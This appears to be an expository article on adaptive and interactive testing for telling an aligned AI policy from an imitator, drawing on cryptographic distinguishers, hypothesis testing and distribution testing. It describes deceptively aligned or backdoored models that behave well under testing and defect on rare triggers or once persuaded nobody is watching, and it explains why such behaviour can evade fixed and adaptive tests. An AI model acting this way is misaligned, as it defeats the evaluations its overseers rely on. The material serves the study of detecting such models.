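# Adaptive and interactive testing for telling an aligned AI from an imitator

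## Testing a policy with fixed inputs and with chosen inputs

In adaptive testing of an AI system, a person or a program picks each input after seeing how the system answered the earlier ones. It is more common to score the system's answers to a fixed set of inputs, such as a benchmark. The choice matters most when the tester wants to know whether a system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers and users intend, or only answers like an aligned system most of the time. Such an imitator can get a perfect score on a fixed test if the test leaves out the inputs that it would answer differently from an aligned system.

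Alignment researchers worry especially about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, compares this to a backdoor. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and much as before on ordinary ones. In the formal version, two functions agree on ordinary inputs up to a small tolerance and disagree on the trigger. ARC points out that the analogy is imperfect, because an attacker plants a backdoor, whereas a deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training. There would therefore be no record of its trigger.

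In the simplest version of the problem, a tester has one system and knows that it is one of two policies. A policy π gives a probability distribution over answers, π(·|x), for each input x. The policy π0 is aligned, and π1 is an imitator that answers as π0 would on most inputs but differently on some. Any input, or feature of inputs, on which π1 answers differently from π0 is a trigger. The tester has only black-box access, which means seeing inputs and outputs but not weights or internal activations. Each input given to the system is a query, and the full record of queries and answers is the transcript. The tester has to guess from the transcript which policy produced it.

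### What one answer can reveal

Suppose that on some request π0 refuses 90% of the time and π1 refuses 60% of the time. The tester asks once and sees a refusal. That is weak evidence for π0, and the standard measure of how weak is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same answer. Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, gives the formula for distributions P and Q over a finite set of answers a:

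TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

For the two refusal rates it comes to 0.3.

If the two policies were equally likely beforehand, the tester's best guess is right with probability ½ + TV/2. After answer a, the tester should name the policy that gives a the higher probability, which is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(a), Q(a)) overall. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, so the maxima add up to 1 + TV. In the example, the tester guesses π0 after a refusal and π1 otherwise, and is right 65% of the time.

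Cryptographers study the same game and call the player a distinguisher. Karpman defines a distinguisher's advantage as the gap between how often it outputs 1 when the sample comes from one distribution and how often it does when the sample comes from the other. No distinguisher has an advantage above the TV, and the rule just given attains it. Guessing by coin toss gives an advantage of 0, always being right gives 1, and a tester who makes the best use of an advantage of 0.3 is right 65% of the time. *The Complexity of Distinguishing Distributions* (Baignères and Vaudenay, 2008) studies the best distinguisher limited to a given number of samples. Likewise, a tester's advantage always depends on how many queries the tester has and what the tester knows.

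To apply the rule, the tester must know how likely each policy is to give each answer. For a real model, nobody has an aligned copy to compare with, so the formula is best read as an upper bound on what any tester could learn from the answer.

### The average input and the worst input

The distance between π0 and π1 varies from input to input, and there are two natural ways to boil it down to one number. The fixed-distribution distance takes some distribution D over inputs, such as the one behind a benchmark, and averages:

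d_D = the average, over x drawn from D, of TV(π0(·|x), π1(·|x))

The supremum distance takes the largest value on any single input that the tester may use:

τ = sup over x of TV(π0(·|x), π1(·|x))

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so d_D is never larger than τ, and it can be smaller by any factor. τ depends on what the tester is allowed to do. A tester who can only type into a chat window has fewer inputs to choose from than one who can also forge search results or tool outputs, and the worst input may be one that only the second tester can use.

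The best possible advantage of a test that draws one random input from D is exactly d_D, because the input is drawn the same way for both policies and only their answers can differ. For n independent samples, the advantage is at most n times the one-sample distance, and *Sublinear bounds on the distinguishing advantage for multiple samples* (2020) adds that for some pairs of distributions it grows that fast. If d_D is one in a million, a benchmark with a thousand random questions therefore has an advantage of at most one in a thousand.

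### How much m queries can add

A tester who chooses the inputs faces a different ceiling, set by τ. The proof uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions draws one value from each, and the two draws may be correlated in any way. *Coupling of Random Systems* (Lanzenberger and Maurer, 2020) builds on a standard lemma that the TV equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two draws differ. For the refusal rates above, one coupling draws a single number u uniformly between 0 and 1, with π0 refusing if u is below 0.9 and π1 refusing if u is below 0.6. The answers differ only when u lands between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time.

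Now let one tester question both policies in two parallel runs, using the same coin tosses for the tester's own random choices. The first query is the same in both runs. Couple the two answers as tightly as the lemma allows, and they agree with probability at least 1 − τ. If they agree, the two records so far are identical, and the tester, who has nothing but the record to go on, picks the same second query in both runs. A policy without memory answers that query by the same rule π(·|x) whatever came before. A fresh coupling therefore makes the second answers agree with probability at least 1 − τ as well, and so on. After m rounds the two transcripts are identical with probability at least (1 − τ)^m. The parallel runs are themselves a coupling of the two transcript distributions, so by the lemma

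TV between transcripts ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)^m

The argument holds however the tester picks the queries, so the same upper limit applies to a clever adaptive strategy and to a list fixed in advance.

With τ = 0.1 and ten queries, the ceiling is 0.65, and the best guess is right at most 83% of the time. The tester can reach this ceiling against some imitators. For example, if π1 answers a prompt one time in ten with something π0 never says, the tester can repeat that prompt and watch for that answer. But if π0 says yes to a question 55% of the time and π1 says yes 45% of the time, τ is still 0.1, yet the transcripts are only 0.24 apart after ten answers, because the tester has to compare frequencies, which is slower.

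When τ = 1, the ceiling is 1 from the first query onward, so the bound does not constrain testers. It constrains them only when the imitator's departures are slight on every input, which excludes an imitator that behaves perfectly until a trigger appears and then does something unmistakable.

### Four kinds of tester

The weakest tester uses fixed inputs that someone drew from D, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. d_D determines what the tester can learn from them.

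A non-adaptive tester has to choose every input before seeing any answers. This tester does better by using what is known about the two policies to put every query where they differ most.

An adaptive tester chooses each query after reading the earlier answers. Suppose that every copy of a system, aligned or not, has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and gives it when asked, and that an imitator misbehaves only when a prompt quotes its own number. The serial number alone is no evidence either way. An adaptive tester can ask for the number, quote it back, and learn from the second answer whether the system is an imitator. A tester who must fix two queries in advance can only guess two numbers, and catches the imitator 0.2% of the time. Cryptographers distinguish adaptive from non-adaptive indistinguishability for this sort of reason. Maurer and Pietrzak's *Composition of Random Systems* shows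 that systems composed from components that are only non-adaptively indistinguishable can withstand adaptive distinguishers too, but the proof needs a new technique.

An interactive tester adapts within a conversation that the system remembers. In this setting, the coupling proof fails if x is a single message. An imitator could answer every isolated message exactly as π0 would, and behave differently only after a user has spent five turns persuading it that nobody is watching. Measured on single messages, τ would be 0, but the full transcripts could differ completely. The proof holds again if x is the whole conversation so far and τ is the largest distance over all possible conversation histories, which vastly outnumber the possible opening messages.

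Lanzenberger and Maurer prove a stronger result for systems with memory, in which each answer may depend on all the earlier rounds. Fixing all of a system's random choices before the interaction starts leaves a deterministic machine, so a random system is a probability distribution over such machines. They prove that two systems can be coupled, meaning that their machines are drawn jointly, so that the two machines differ with probability exactly equal to the best adaptive tester's advantage. If that advantage is 0.05, the systems can be thought of as the same machine 95% of the time, before anyone has asked a question. The theorem reduces comparing two systems under every possible line of questioning to comparing two distributions, and it covers testers with unlimited computing power.

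### A difference on one prompt in a million

Suppose there are a million prompts, all equally likely under D. π0 and π1 answer identically on all but one of them, and on that one they never give the same answer. The fixed-distribution distance is then 0.000001, and the supremum distance is 1.

A tester who knows the trigger prompt needs only one query to be certain whether the system is an imitator. Without that knowledge, a tester who tries the prompts in random order without repeating any needs about 500,000 queries on average to find the trigger. A test of 1,000 random prompts finds it with probability 0.1%, so a tester who began at even odds will then guess correctly at best 50.05% of the time. If the test doesn't find the trigger, that tester should lower the probability of an imitator only to 49.975%. A deployed imitator that receives ten million prompts a day from the same distribution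 will receive the trigger about ten times a day.

Adaptivity does not help in this example. Every answer before the trigger is the one π0 would have given, so the transcript holds no hint about where to look next. The serial-number imitator was easy to catch because an innocuous answer pointed to the trigger. The value of adaptive testing depends heavily on whether real imitators leave such pointers, which is an empirical question.

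The supremum distance is the largest difference any tester could see, while the distinguishing advantage measures what a particular tester will see, given its knowledge and number of queries. In the example, the supremum distance is 1, but the distinguishing advantage with 1,000 random prompts is 0.001. People easily confuse the two because "an adaptive tester can use the worst input" sounds like a statement about what adaptive testers actually do.

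Cryptography makes a similar distinction. LibreTexts' textbook page *Indistinguishability* defines advantage for one particular program, and calls two systems indistinguishable only if every polynomial-time program behaves nearly the same with both. That includes a program with the trigger prompt already written into it, even if nobody has that program, so the two policies above are easy to tell apart by this standard. Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by having the system draw its secret at random, so that no program can contain it beforehand. If we likewise treat the trigger's position as random from the tester's point of view, trying m different prompts gives an advantage of m in a million.

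### Christiano's adversary

The idea of searching for the worst input entered AI alignment largely through Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. He describes an early version in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). An agent works through episodes, each of which produces a transcript of observations and actions. During training, an oracle can inspect any transcript, including an invented one, and judge whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a human analyst or, for a more capable agent, a team of humans and AI systems. It should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the situation was plausible enough that the agent ought to have handled it. The first condition is needed because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does.

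With unlimited calls to the oracle, the problem is easy. Before each episode, one could run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none turns up. Christiano notes that this process converges if the agent is a competent learner. Because the search is exponential, he replaces it with a game in which an adversary plays the environment and alternates moves with the agent, which makes it an interactive test in the sense above. When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the agent's training data as a failure and into the adversary's as a success. The agent proceeds to a real episode only after the adversary has tried a set number of times and failed.

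The tester needs less in this setup than in the guessing game, because the adversary requires only a judge that recognizes a terrible decision on sight, not an aligned policy for comparison. But the method relies on the hope that if the adversary cannot produce a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either, which means inferring the supremum from one tester's advantage. Christiano expected serious problems and did not think the method could work on its own.

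In 2018 he argued more broadly that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough if one failure can do irreversible damage. He aimed to prevent only malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works toward an unintended goal, and set aside ordinary mistakes made by a system facing problems beyond its ability. He also warned that if the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, the thirtieth takes about 34 years, and kinds of failure that no training procedure has found will occur in the real world.

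In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) adopts Christiano's notion of acceptability as the standard that the adversary enforces. Acceptability must be defined so that a model that is always acceptable and does well on average is good enough, and so that requiring acceptability does not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. The adversary looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalizes the model for that behavior. Hubinger argues that simply adding acceptability to the training objective would give a weaker guarantee, one that holds only on average and only while deployment resembles training.

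*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the approach on a classifier that filters text completions, using tools to help human adversaries find its failures. Christiano had already given the standard counterexample, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of the number RSA-2048, which no adversary can yet compute. He had also proposed letting the adversary describe a bad situation without having to produce one.

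## Theory: choosing inputs when both policies are known

Christiano's adversary has to search for a failure without knowing where the model will fail. Suppose instead that the tester knows the probability that π0 and π1 each give to every answer to every input, and only has to identify which of the two is answering. Experimenters who can sample from both models come close to this position. This case separates two possible uses of adaptive testing, discovering where two policies differ and making good use of a difference the tester already knows about. Adaptivity helps surprisingly little with the second if the tester has many queries, just two candidates and a system without memory. It helps more when one of those conditions fails.

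### Many queries and two policies

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(a)/Q(a)) over answers a drawn from P. It measures how fast evidence against Q builds up when the answers come from P. The order of P and Q matters. For the earlier request, which π0 refuses 90% of the time and π1 refuses 60% of the time, each answer adds an average of 0.226 (using natural logarithms) to the evidence for π0 if π0 is answering, and 0.311 to the evidence for π1 if π1 is answering.

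The tester can err by calling an aligned system an imitator (a false alarm) or by calling an imitator aligned (a miss). Hayashi (2008), in *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods and its application to quantum system*, gives the tester exactly n queries and requires a false-alarm rate below some fixed level, such as 5%. His theorem concerns two known channels, a channel being a rule that assigns each input a distribution over outputs, as a policy does. As n grows, the lowest achievable miss rate falls roughly like e^(−nK), where

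K = sup over x of KL(π0(·|x) ‖ π1(·|x))

For channels W and W̄, Hayashi writes K as the supremum of D(W_x‖W̄_x) over inputs x. K is the best error exponent, and a tester attains it by giving the system the single best input n times. If the refusal request is the best input, each further query multiplies the miss rate by about 0.8 in the long run, so ten queries cut it to about a tenth. The permitted false-alarm level does not affect the exponent, so tolerating 50% false alarms instead of 5% does not make the miss rate fall any faster in the long run.

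To see why adaptive choice adds nothing, consider the divergence between the two distributions of transcripts. It is a sum with one term per round, and each term is the average divergence between the two policies' answers to that round's query. The tester's own choices add nothing to the sum, because the tester follows the same rule whichever policy is answering. Each term is at most K, because the policies have no memory. The whole transcript therefore carries a divergence of at most nK. The verdict is a function of the transcript, and processing data cannot increase a divergence, which gives

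−log(miss rate) ≤ (nK + h) / (1 − f)

Here f is the false-alarm rate, and h is a correction that depends on f and never exceeds 0.69. With K = 0.226, 20 queries and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no tester can bring the miss rate below 0.7%, however it adapts its queries to the answers.

Hayashi proves a similar result for a tester who minimizes the sum of the two error rates. The exponent is then the largest Chernoff information of any input. An input's Chernoff information is the maximum, over s between 0 and 1, of −log Σ π0(a|x)^(1−s) π1(a|x)^s. For the refusal request it is 0.068, so the tester needs about 34 queries, rather than ten, to cut the error by a factor of ten. Repeating a single input is again enough. If the tester requires the miss rate to fall faster than e^(−nK), the probability of clearing an aligned system falls toward zero in the long run. Slowing that fall can take a random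 mixture of two inputs, but adaptive choice does not help there either.

The theorem requires exactly two candidates, a system without memory and a number of queries fixed beforehand. It also requires a technical condition, which holds if there are finitely many inputs and answers and both policies give every answer with positive probability. If the two policies never give the same answer to an input, that input has infinite divergence and a single query tells them apart. Hayashi contrasts his result with estimating an unknown number, where adaptive measurement improves accuracy in the long run because the best measurement depends on the value being estimated. With two known policies, the best input for reducing misses is the same for every query.

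### Two queries

An error exponent ignores constant factors, and in a short test these can matter a great deal. Harrow, Hassidim and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive versus non-adaptive strategies for quantum channel discrimination*, give small examples in which adaptivity helps a tester who has two queries and starts at even odds. One of them has four inputs and three possible answers, here labeled A, B and C:

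| Input | π0: A | π0: B | π0: C | π1: A | π1: B | π1: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With one query, the tester should use input 1, and the best guess is then right with probability ½(0.86 + 0.85) = 0.855. Input 2 gives 0.85, and inputs 3 and 4 give 0.75.

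If the tester has to fix two queries in advance, the best pair is 2 and 3. Under π0 the answers are AA, BA or CA, with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Under π1 those three have probabilities 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, and so do AB, BB and CB, which π0 never produces. Taking the larger probability for each pair of answers gives

½(0.45 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05) = 0.90

Input 1, the best single query, does not appear in this pair. Using it twice gives only 0.859.

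An adaptive tester starts with input 1. If the response is A, the tester gives input 3 next. The path "A, then A" has probability 0.86 under π0 and 0.075 under π1, and the path "A, then B" has probability 0 under π0 and 0.075 under π1. Taking the larger probability for each path gives a total of 0.935. If the first response is B, the tester gives input 4 next. The path "B, then A" has probability 0.07 under π0 and 0 under π1, and the path "B, then B" has probability 0.07 under π0 and 0.85 under π1, so the larger probabilities add up to 0.92. The success rate is ½(0.935 + 0.92) = 0.9275.

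The tester gains by choosing the second query according to which policy the first answer favors. An answer of A makes π0 about 85% likely, so the main risk is that the system is π1. Input 3 reveals a π1 system half the time and never makes a π0 system look like π1. Input 4 does the same with the two policies swapped. A tester who must choose both queries in advance can include only one of these inputs without dropping the first query.

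The best input also depends on the length of the test. A tester who repeats input 3 makes a mistake only if π1 answers A every time, so each repetition halves the error, whereas repeating input 1 multiplies the error by about 0.70 per query in the long run. Input 3 is a poor choice for a single query but a much better one for a long series.

In another example, the best first query in an adaptive test differs from the best single query. The best single query gives a success rate of 0.868, because two of its answers each favor a different policy by 9 to 1 and a third, which comes up 8% of the time, is equally likely under both. A second query gives only 0.86 by itself. Its neutral answer comes up 20% of the time, but its other two answers each favor a different policy by 19 to 1. Opening with this second query works better in an adaptive test, because the tester learns from the answer how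 much doubt remains and can choose the follow-up accordingly. The success rate is then 0.9536, compared with 0.9336 for the best pair of queries fixed in advance.

### When certainty is possible

Harrow and colleagues also prove that if no single query separates two such policies perfectly, no finite number of queries does, adaptive or not. The coupling bound implies this too, since (1 − τ)^m stays above zero whenever τ is below 1, but their argument also shows that a perfect test would have to include an input that separates the policies on its own. Suppose a strategy with n queries is always right, and stop it just before the last query. If no record at that point could have come from both policies, the tester already knows the answer, and n − 1 queries were enough. If some record could have come from either policy, the last query after that record must be an input on which the two policies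 never give the same answer, so that input alone would have separated them. In the first case, the same argument applies to the remaining n − 1 queries, and repeating it eventually leads to such an input.

This result does not hold for quantum channels. The paper's main example is a pair of devices that each give out a "key" state on request and identify themselves when they receive their own key back. Two adaptive queries tell the devices apart with certainty, but no finite number of queries fixed in advance does. If the keys were two different ordinary answers, the tester could tell the devices apart by reading their keys and would not need to adapt. Two quantum states can differ without any measurement reliably telling them apart, but the tester can still feed one back without measuring it. Salek, Hayashi and Winter (2020) show in *When are Adaptive Strategies in Asymptotic Quantum Channel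 Discrimination Useful?* that adaptive testing keeps its advantage for this pair in long tests, where the non-adaptive error exponent stays finite.

### More than two candidates

A tester who suspects an imitator usually considers more than one possible imitator. With three or more candidate policies, the best input can depend on which one currently seems most likely, and choosing inputs adaptively can then improve even the error exponent.

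*Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) confirms that adaptive choice does not improve the error exponent for two hypotheses and a fixed number of observations, then gives an example with three hypotheses. An event occurs at one of three locations, each with its own sensor. The sensor at the event outputs 1 with a small probability, say 0.1, and the other two output 1 with probability 0.9. The observer can read one sensor at a time. The same probabilities would apply to three imitators, each with its own prompt that it answers differently from the other two.

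An observer with a fixed schedule does best to divide the readings equally among the three sensors. For any two locations, the sensor at the remaining one behaves identically whichever of the two has the event, so only two thirds of the readings help to decide between them. The exponent is therefore two thirds of the Chernoff information of a useful reading, or 0.341. An adaptive observer reads the sensor at whichever location currently looks most likely, and each reading helps to distinguish that location from both of the others. This strategy has an exponent of at least 0.445, so it needs at least 23% fewer readings for the same very low error rate. No strategy with a fixed number of readings can have an exponent above 0.511. Nitinawarat and colleagues do not know the exact optimum in general and describe finding it as hard even for three hypotheses.

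The idea of testing the current leader goes back to 1959, when the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a procedure for tests that can stop at any time. At each step, the tester identifies the leader, which is the candidate that best fits the record so far. The tester then draws the next input from a probability distribution chosen to maximize the leader's average divergence from its closest rival. The test stops once the record is sufficiently more probable under the leader than under the runner-up. Chernoff considered two hypotheses, each of which could cover many distributions, as "this is some imitator or other" does. Bessler extended the procedure to several hypotheses in 1960.

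Both proofs assume that every input separates every pair of candidates at least slightly. Imitators violate this assumption because they answer most prompts just as π0 does. Nitinawarat and colleagues remove the assumption by having the tester occasionally use an input drawn uniformly at random, regardless of which candidate is currently leading. They prove that, whichever candidate is the true one, no other test needs fewer queries on average, to leading order, as the error rate goes to zero.

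Their formula implies that clearing an aligned system can take far more queries than confirming that a system is an imitator. Suppose there are N possible imitators, and each departs from π0 only on its own prompt and to the same degree. While the evidence favors one imitator, the tester can use that imitator's prompt for every query. While the evidence favors π0, the tester has to spread the queries over all N prompts, so the evidence against each imitator grows only 1/N as fast. With a thousand known imitators, clearing an aligned system to a very low error rate takes on the order of a thousand times as many queries as confirming an imitator.

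### Stopping early

Allowing the tester to stop early changes the result for two policies too. In a test of fixed length, errors come from unlucky runs, in which one policy produces a record typical of the other. A tester who can continue asks more questions in those runs. The average length of the test then depends on how fast evidence builds up in ordinary runs. This rate is KL(π0‖π1) per query when π0 is answering and KL(π1‖π0) when π1 is.

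Suppose that prompt A draws an odd answer from π1 30% of the time and from π0 1% of the time, and that prompt B does the reverse. If π1 is answering, prompt A yields an average of 0.78 nats of evidence per query and prompt B yields 0.31. If π0 is answering, the values swap. An adaptive tester uses A while the system looks like π1 and B while it looks like π0, and collects about 0.78 nats per query either way. A tester who must fix the order of the prompts in advance, but can still stop at any time, does best by using both equally. This yields 0.54 nats per query, so the tester needs about 43% more queries to reach the same very low error rate.

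In *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) define the tester's loss as the number of queries plus a penalty L for a wrong verdict. They prove that with two hypotheses, the saving from choosing inputs adaptively grows in proportion to log L if and only if the input with the largest KL(π0‖π1) differs from the input with the largest KL(π1‖π0). If one input maximizes both divergences, the tester can repeat it, and adaptivity adds nothing to leading order. Letting the tester stop early always gives a saving that grows with log L.

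In the paper's numerical example, which has two kinds of noisy measurement, a tester who can stop early but must fix the order of the measurements needs 31% more of them than a fully adaptive tester when L is large. A tester who must also fix the number of measurements needs at least 3.3 times as many as the adaptive one. Most of the saving therefore comes from being able to stop early. A simple adaptive rule achieves the full gain to leading order. It first uses inputs that separate all pairs of hypotheses, then switches to inputs that test the currently most likely hypothesis.

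### Systems that remember

All these results except the quantum ones assume that, given the current input, the answer does not depend on earlier inputs and answers. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) states this assumption explicitly for the line of work that Chernoff began. A chat system violates the assumption when it refers to something the user wrote earlier.

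In Ueli Maurer's theory of random systems (2002), a system with memory is a list of rules, one for each round, which give the probability of the next answer in view of all the messages and answers so far. The distance between two systems is the largest advantage that any adaptive tester with m queries can achieve. Write P(a1…am | x1…xm) for the probability that the first system gives the answers a1 to am as the messages x1 to xm arrive one by one, and Q for the same probability under the second system. A tester who fixes the messages in advance has an advantage of at most

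½ max over x1…xm of Σ over a1…am of |P − Q|

For an adaptive tester the limit is

½ max over x1 Σ over a1 max over x2 Σ over a2 … max over xm Σ over am |P − Q|

The two expressions differ only in the order of the operations. The adaptive tester chooses x2 separately for each possible a1, while the other tester needs one x2 that works reasonably well for all of them. For two rounds and a system without memory, this calculation gives the figures of 0.9275 and 0.90. It soon becomes impractical with more rounds, because 1,000 messages and 1,000 answers to choose from in each round give 10^30 possible conversations after five rounds.

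With memory, the order of the operations can change the advantage from almost 0 to 1. Suppose a system opens each conversation by stating a random six-digit code. π0 and π1 then answer every message identically, except that they always answer differently when the message repeats the code. Under the first formula, any fixed message matches one code in a million, so the advantage is 0.000001. Under the second, the tester picks the matching message for each code, so the advantage is 1 from the first conversation. Unlike the serial number in the earlier example, the code changes every time, so a tester with fixed messages cannot eliminate codes one by one and needs about 693,000 conversations for an even chance of a single match.

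The code works like the key in the quantum example but needs no quantum mechanics. The proof about perfect separation does not apply, because the decisive input is a message and the code that came before it, and the tester controls only the message.

Some interfaces let the tester write both sides of the conversation. If the system's behavior depends only on the conversation's text, the tester can invent a conversation in which the system has already stated the code 123456, and a prepared script ending in 123456 will separate the two policies at once. The tester needs to adapt only if the system stores the code somewhere the tester cannot write to, or if the tester must wait for the system to write its own side of the conversation.

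Hayashi's theorem still applies to a system with memory if the system starts afresh with every conversation. Each conversation then counts as one query, and the input is the tester's complete plan for it, including what to send after each possible answer. Changing the plan between conversations does not improve the exponent, but adapting within a conversation can improve it greatly. Suppose that when the tester sends the code back, π0 refuses 90% of the time and π1 refuses 60% of the time. A tester who always sends the code back gets a divergence of 0.226 per conversation. A tester who sends a fixed message gets a millionth of that, and so needs about a million times as many conversations to reach the same very low miss rate.

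## Theory: choosing queries when the other distribution is unknown

Hayashi's theorem applies to a tester who knows both policies. In practice, a tester rarely knows how an imitator would answer, and has at best a reference for comparison, such as an earlier version of the model or a copy from a trusted source. Computer scientists call this problem distribution testing. In the simplest case, there is one prompt, and the system's answers to it follow an unknown distribution p over n possible outcomes. The tester has to decide whether p equals a reference distribution q or is γ-far from it, meaning their total variation distance is at least γ. If the distance is above 0 but below γ, either verdict is acceptable. By convention, a test has to be right at least two-thirds of the time, and a tester who wants more certainty can repeat it and take a majority vote.

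*ANACONDA* (Kamath and Tzamos, 2018) defines three versions of the problem, each harder than the one before. In uniformity testing, q gives every outcome the same probability. In identity testing, q can be any distribution, and the tester knows it fully. In equivalence testing, both distributions are unknown and the tester can only sample from them. Comparing a suspect model with a trusted copy is equivalence testing if the tester can only query the copy.

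### Why ordinary samples are not enough

Suppose p is uniform over a random half of n outcomes. Its distance from the uniform distribution over all n is ½, which is large. But a tester who doesn't know which half is missing can detect the difference only through repeated outcomes, which are somewhat more common under p. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about √n samples. With far fewer samples, the outcomes are usually all distinct under both distributions, so the tester can't tell them apart.

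This is infeasible for large n. A hundred coin tosses have 2^100 possible outcomes. There are about as many possible 20-token answers if each token (a word or piece of a word) has 30 plausible choices. The square root of 2^100 is about 10^15, and collecting that many samples at a thousand per second would take about 36,000 years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) studies identity testing for language models in this setting. The reference is a weighted automaton, a finite machine that assigns probabilities to strings, and the tester can only draw ordinary samples from the model. Because the set of possible texts is infinite, the algorithm reduces it to a finite set and then applies the best available test for finite sets. It still needs more samples as that set grows.

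### Comparing two outcomes at a time

Two groups independently proposed letting the tester name a set of outcomes and receive a sample from p restricted to that set, which is called conditional sampling. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2013) illustrates this with a lottery machine. An inspector could run the machine with all the balls in it and record the winners, but can also load only a few balls and see which one comes out. Loading only a few gives a conditional sample if each ball's chances depend only on its own physical characteristics.

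*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) gives a test for whether a distribution p over n outcomes is uniform, using sets of just two outcomes. The tester draws one outcome from p and picks another uniformly at random from all n. It then samples repeatedly from p restricted to this pair and counts how often each outcome appears. If p is uniform, each appears half the time.

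Suppose instead that half of the outcomes have probability 1.2/n and the other half 0.8/n, so p is at distance 0.1 from uniform. Half of all pairs drawn this way contain one outcome of each kind. In such a pair, the heavier outcome comes back 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60% of the time. Telling 60% from 50% with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 270 queries. The chance that none of ten pairs contains both kinds is only 0.1%, so a few thousand queries are enough to tell p from uniform, whether n is a thousand or 2^100.

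This works because conditioning on two outcomes rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With 2^100 outcomes, each outcome's probability differs from uniform by no more than about 1.6 × 10^−31, which is too small to detect with any feasible number of ordinary samples. Within a pair, the same relative difference becomes a gap of ten percentage points. Kamath and Tzamos describe this effect in general terms, showing that a discrepancy of order γ/n on each outcome grows to order γ within the pair.

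The test draws one outcome from p and picks the other uniformly because p can deviate from uniform in different ways. If one outcome has probability 0.1 and the rest are equally likely, a draw from p finds the heavy outcome one time in ten, but a uniform pick almost never does. If p never produces a certain tenth of the outcomes, only uniform picks can find them, and they do so one time in ten. Canonne and colleagues prove that if p is γ-far from uniform, taking a number of draws proportional to 1/γ from each source will probably include an outcome that is clearly too heavy and one that is clearly too light. Testing every such pair takes about 1/γ² × 1/γ², or 1/γ⁴, queries. A more careful version needs about 1/γ², up to logarithmic factors, and every test using conditional samples needs at least order 1/γ².

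### From a uniform reference to an unknown one

Querying pairs of outcomes works less well when the reference distribution q is not uniform. Suppose q gives one outcome probability 10^−5 and another 10^−20. When restricted to this pair, q returns the first outcome practically every time, and so does p, even if p gives the second outcome a thousand times the probability that q does. In general, comparing two probabilities that differ by a factor of up to R takes a number of queries proportional to R.

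Canonne and colleagues solve this by comparing a single outcome with a set of outcomes. In identity testing the tester knows q, so it can pick a set of rare outcomes whose total probability under q is about the same as that of the single outcome. If p equals q, a sample conditioned on the two together will be the single outcome about half the time and a member of the set otherwise. The number of queries again does not depend on n. If the tester can only condition on pairs, the number must grow at least as fast as the square root of (log n / log log n).

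In equivalence testing, the tester knows neither distribution and has to discover which outcomes have comparable weights. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018), in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries*, prove that the number of queries must therefore grow with n, even for adaptive testers. *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model* (2023) raises the lower bound to nearly log log n, which matches the best algorithms' dependence on n. Intuitively, the growth is this slow because weights can range over about log n scales, each a factor of two apart, and a tester who halves the range of possible scales at each step needs about log log n steps.

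*Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) compiles the best known results for all three problems. The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Access | Uniformity | Identity | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | √n / γ² | √n / γ² | the larger of n^(2/3) / γ^(4/3) and √n / γ² |
| Non-adaptive conditional samples | at least log n + 1/γ², at most (log n)/γ² | at least log n + 1/γ², at most (log n)/γ² | (log n)/γ² |
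| Adaptive conditional samples | 1/γ² | 1/γ² | at least log log n + 1/γ², at most (log log n)/γ + 1/γ⁵ |

For n = 2^100, ignoring γ and constants, uniformity testing takes about 10^15 ordinary samples, about 100 non-adaptive conditional samples, or a number of adaptive conditional samples that does not depend on n. Equivalence testing takes about 10^20 ordinary samples or about 100 non-adaptive conditional samples. With adaptive conditional samples, the term that grows with n is only about 7.

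The non-adaptive figure for equivalence is new. Kamath and Tzamos's earlier upper bound grew like (log n)^12, which is far smaller than n^(2/3) when n is extremely large. But at n = 2^100 it is 10^24, which is more than the number of ordinary samples needed without it. Kamath has since reduced the exponent from 12 to 1, and discloses that the algorithm and its analysis came from a collaboration with an AI model.

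Leaving out γ makes the adaptive tester look better than it is. At γ = 0.1, the term 1/γ⁵ is 100,000, while the non-adaptive formula gives 10,000. An adaptive tester can always run the non-adaptive test, so for equivalence testing at this distance, the known bounds show no gain from adapting until n reaches roughly 2^1000. The gain is clearer for uniformity and identity, where the adaptive tester needs about 100 queries and the non-adaptive upper bound is 10,000. These figures are rough because the constants are missing. All of the methods still have the factor 1/γ², so in the worst case, detecting a difference of one in a million takes an extremely large number of queries, however small n is.

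### One round of adaptivity

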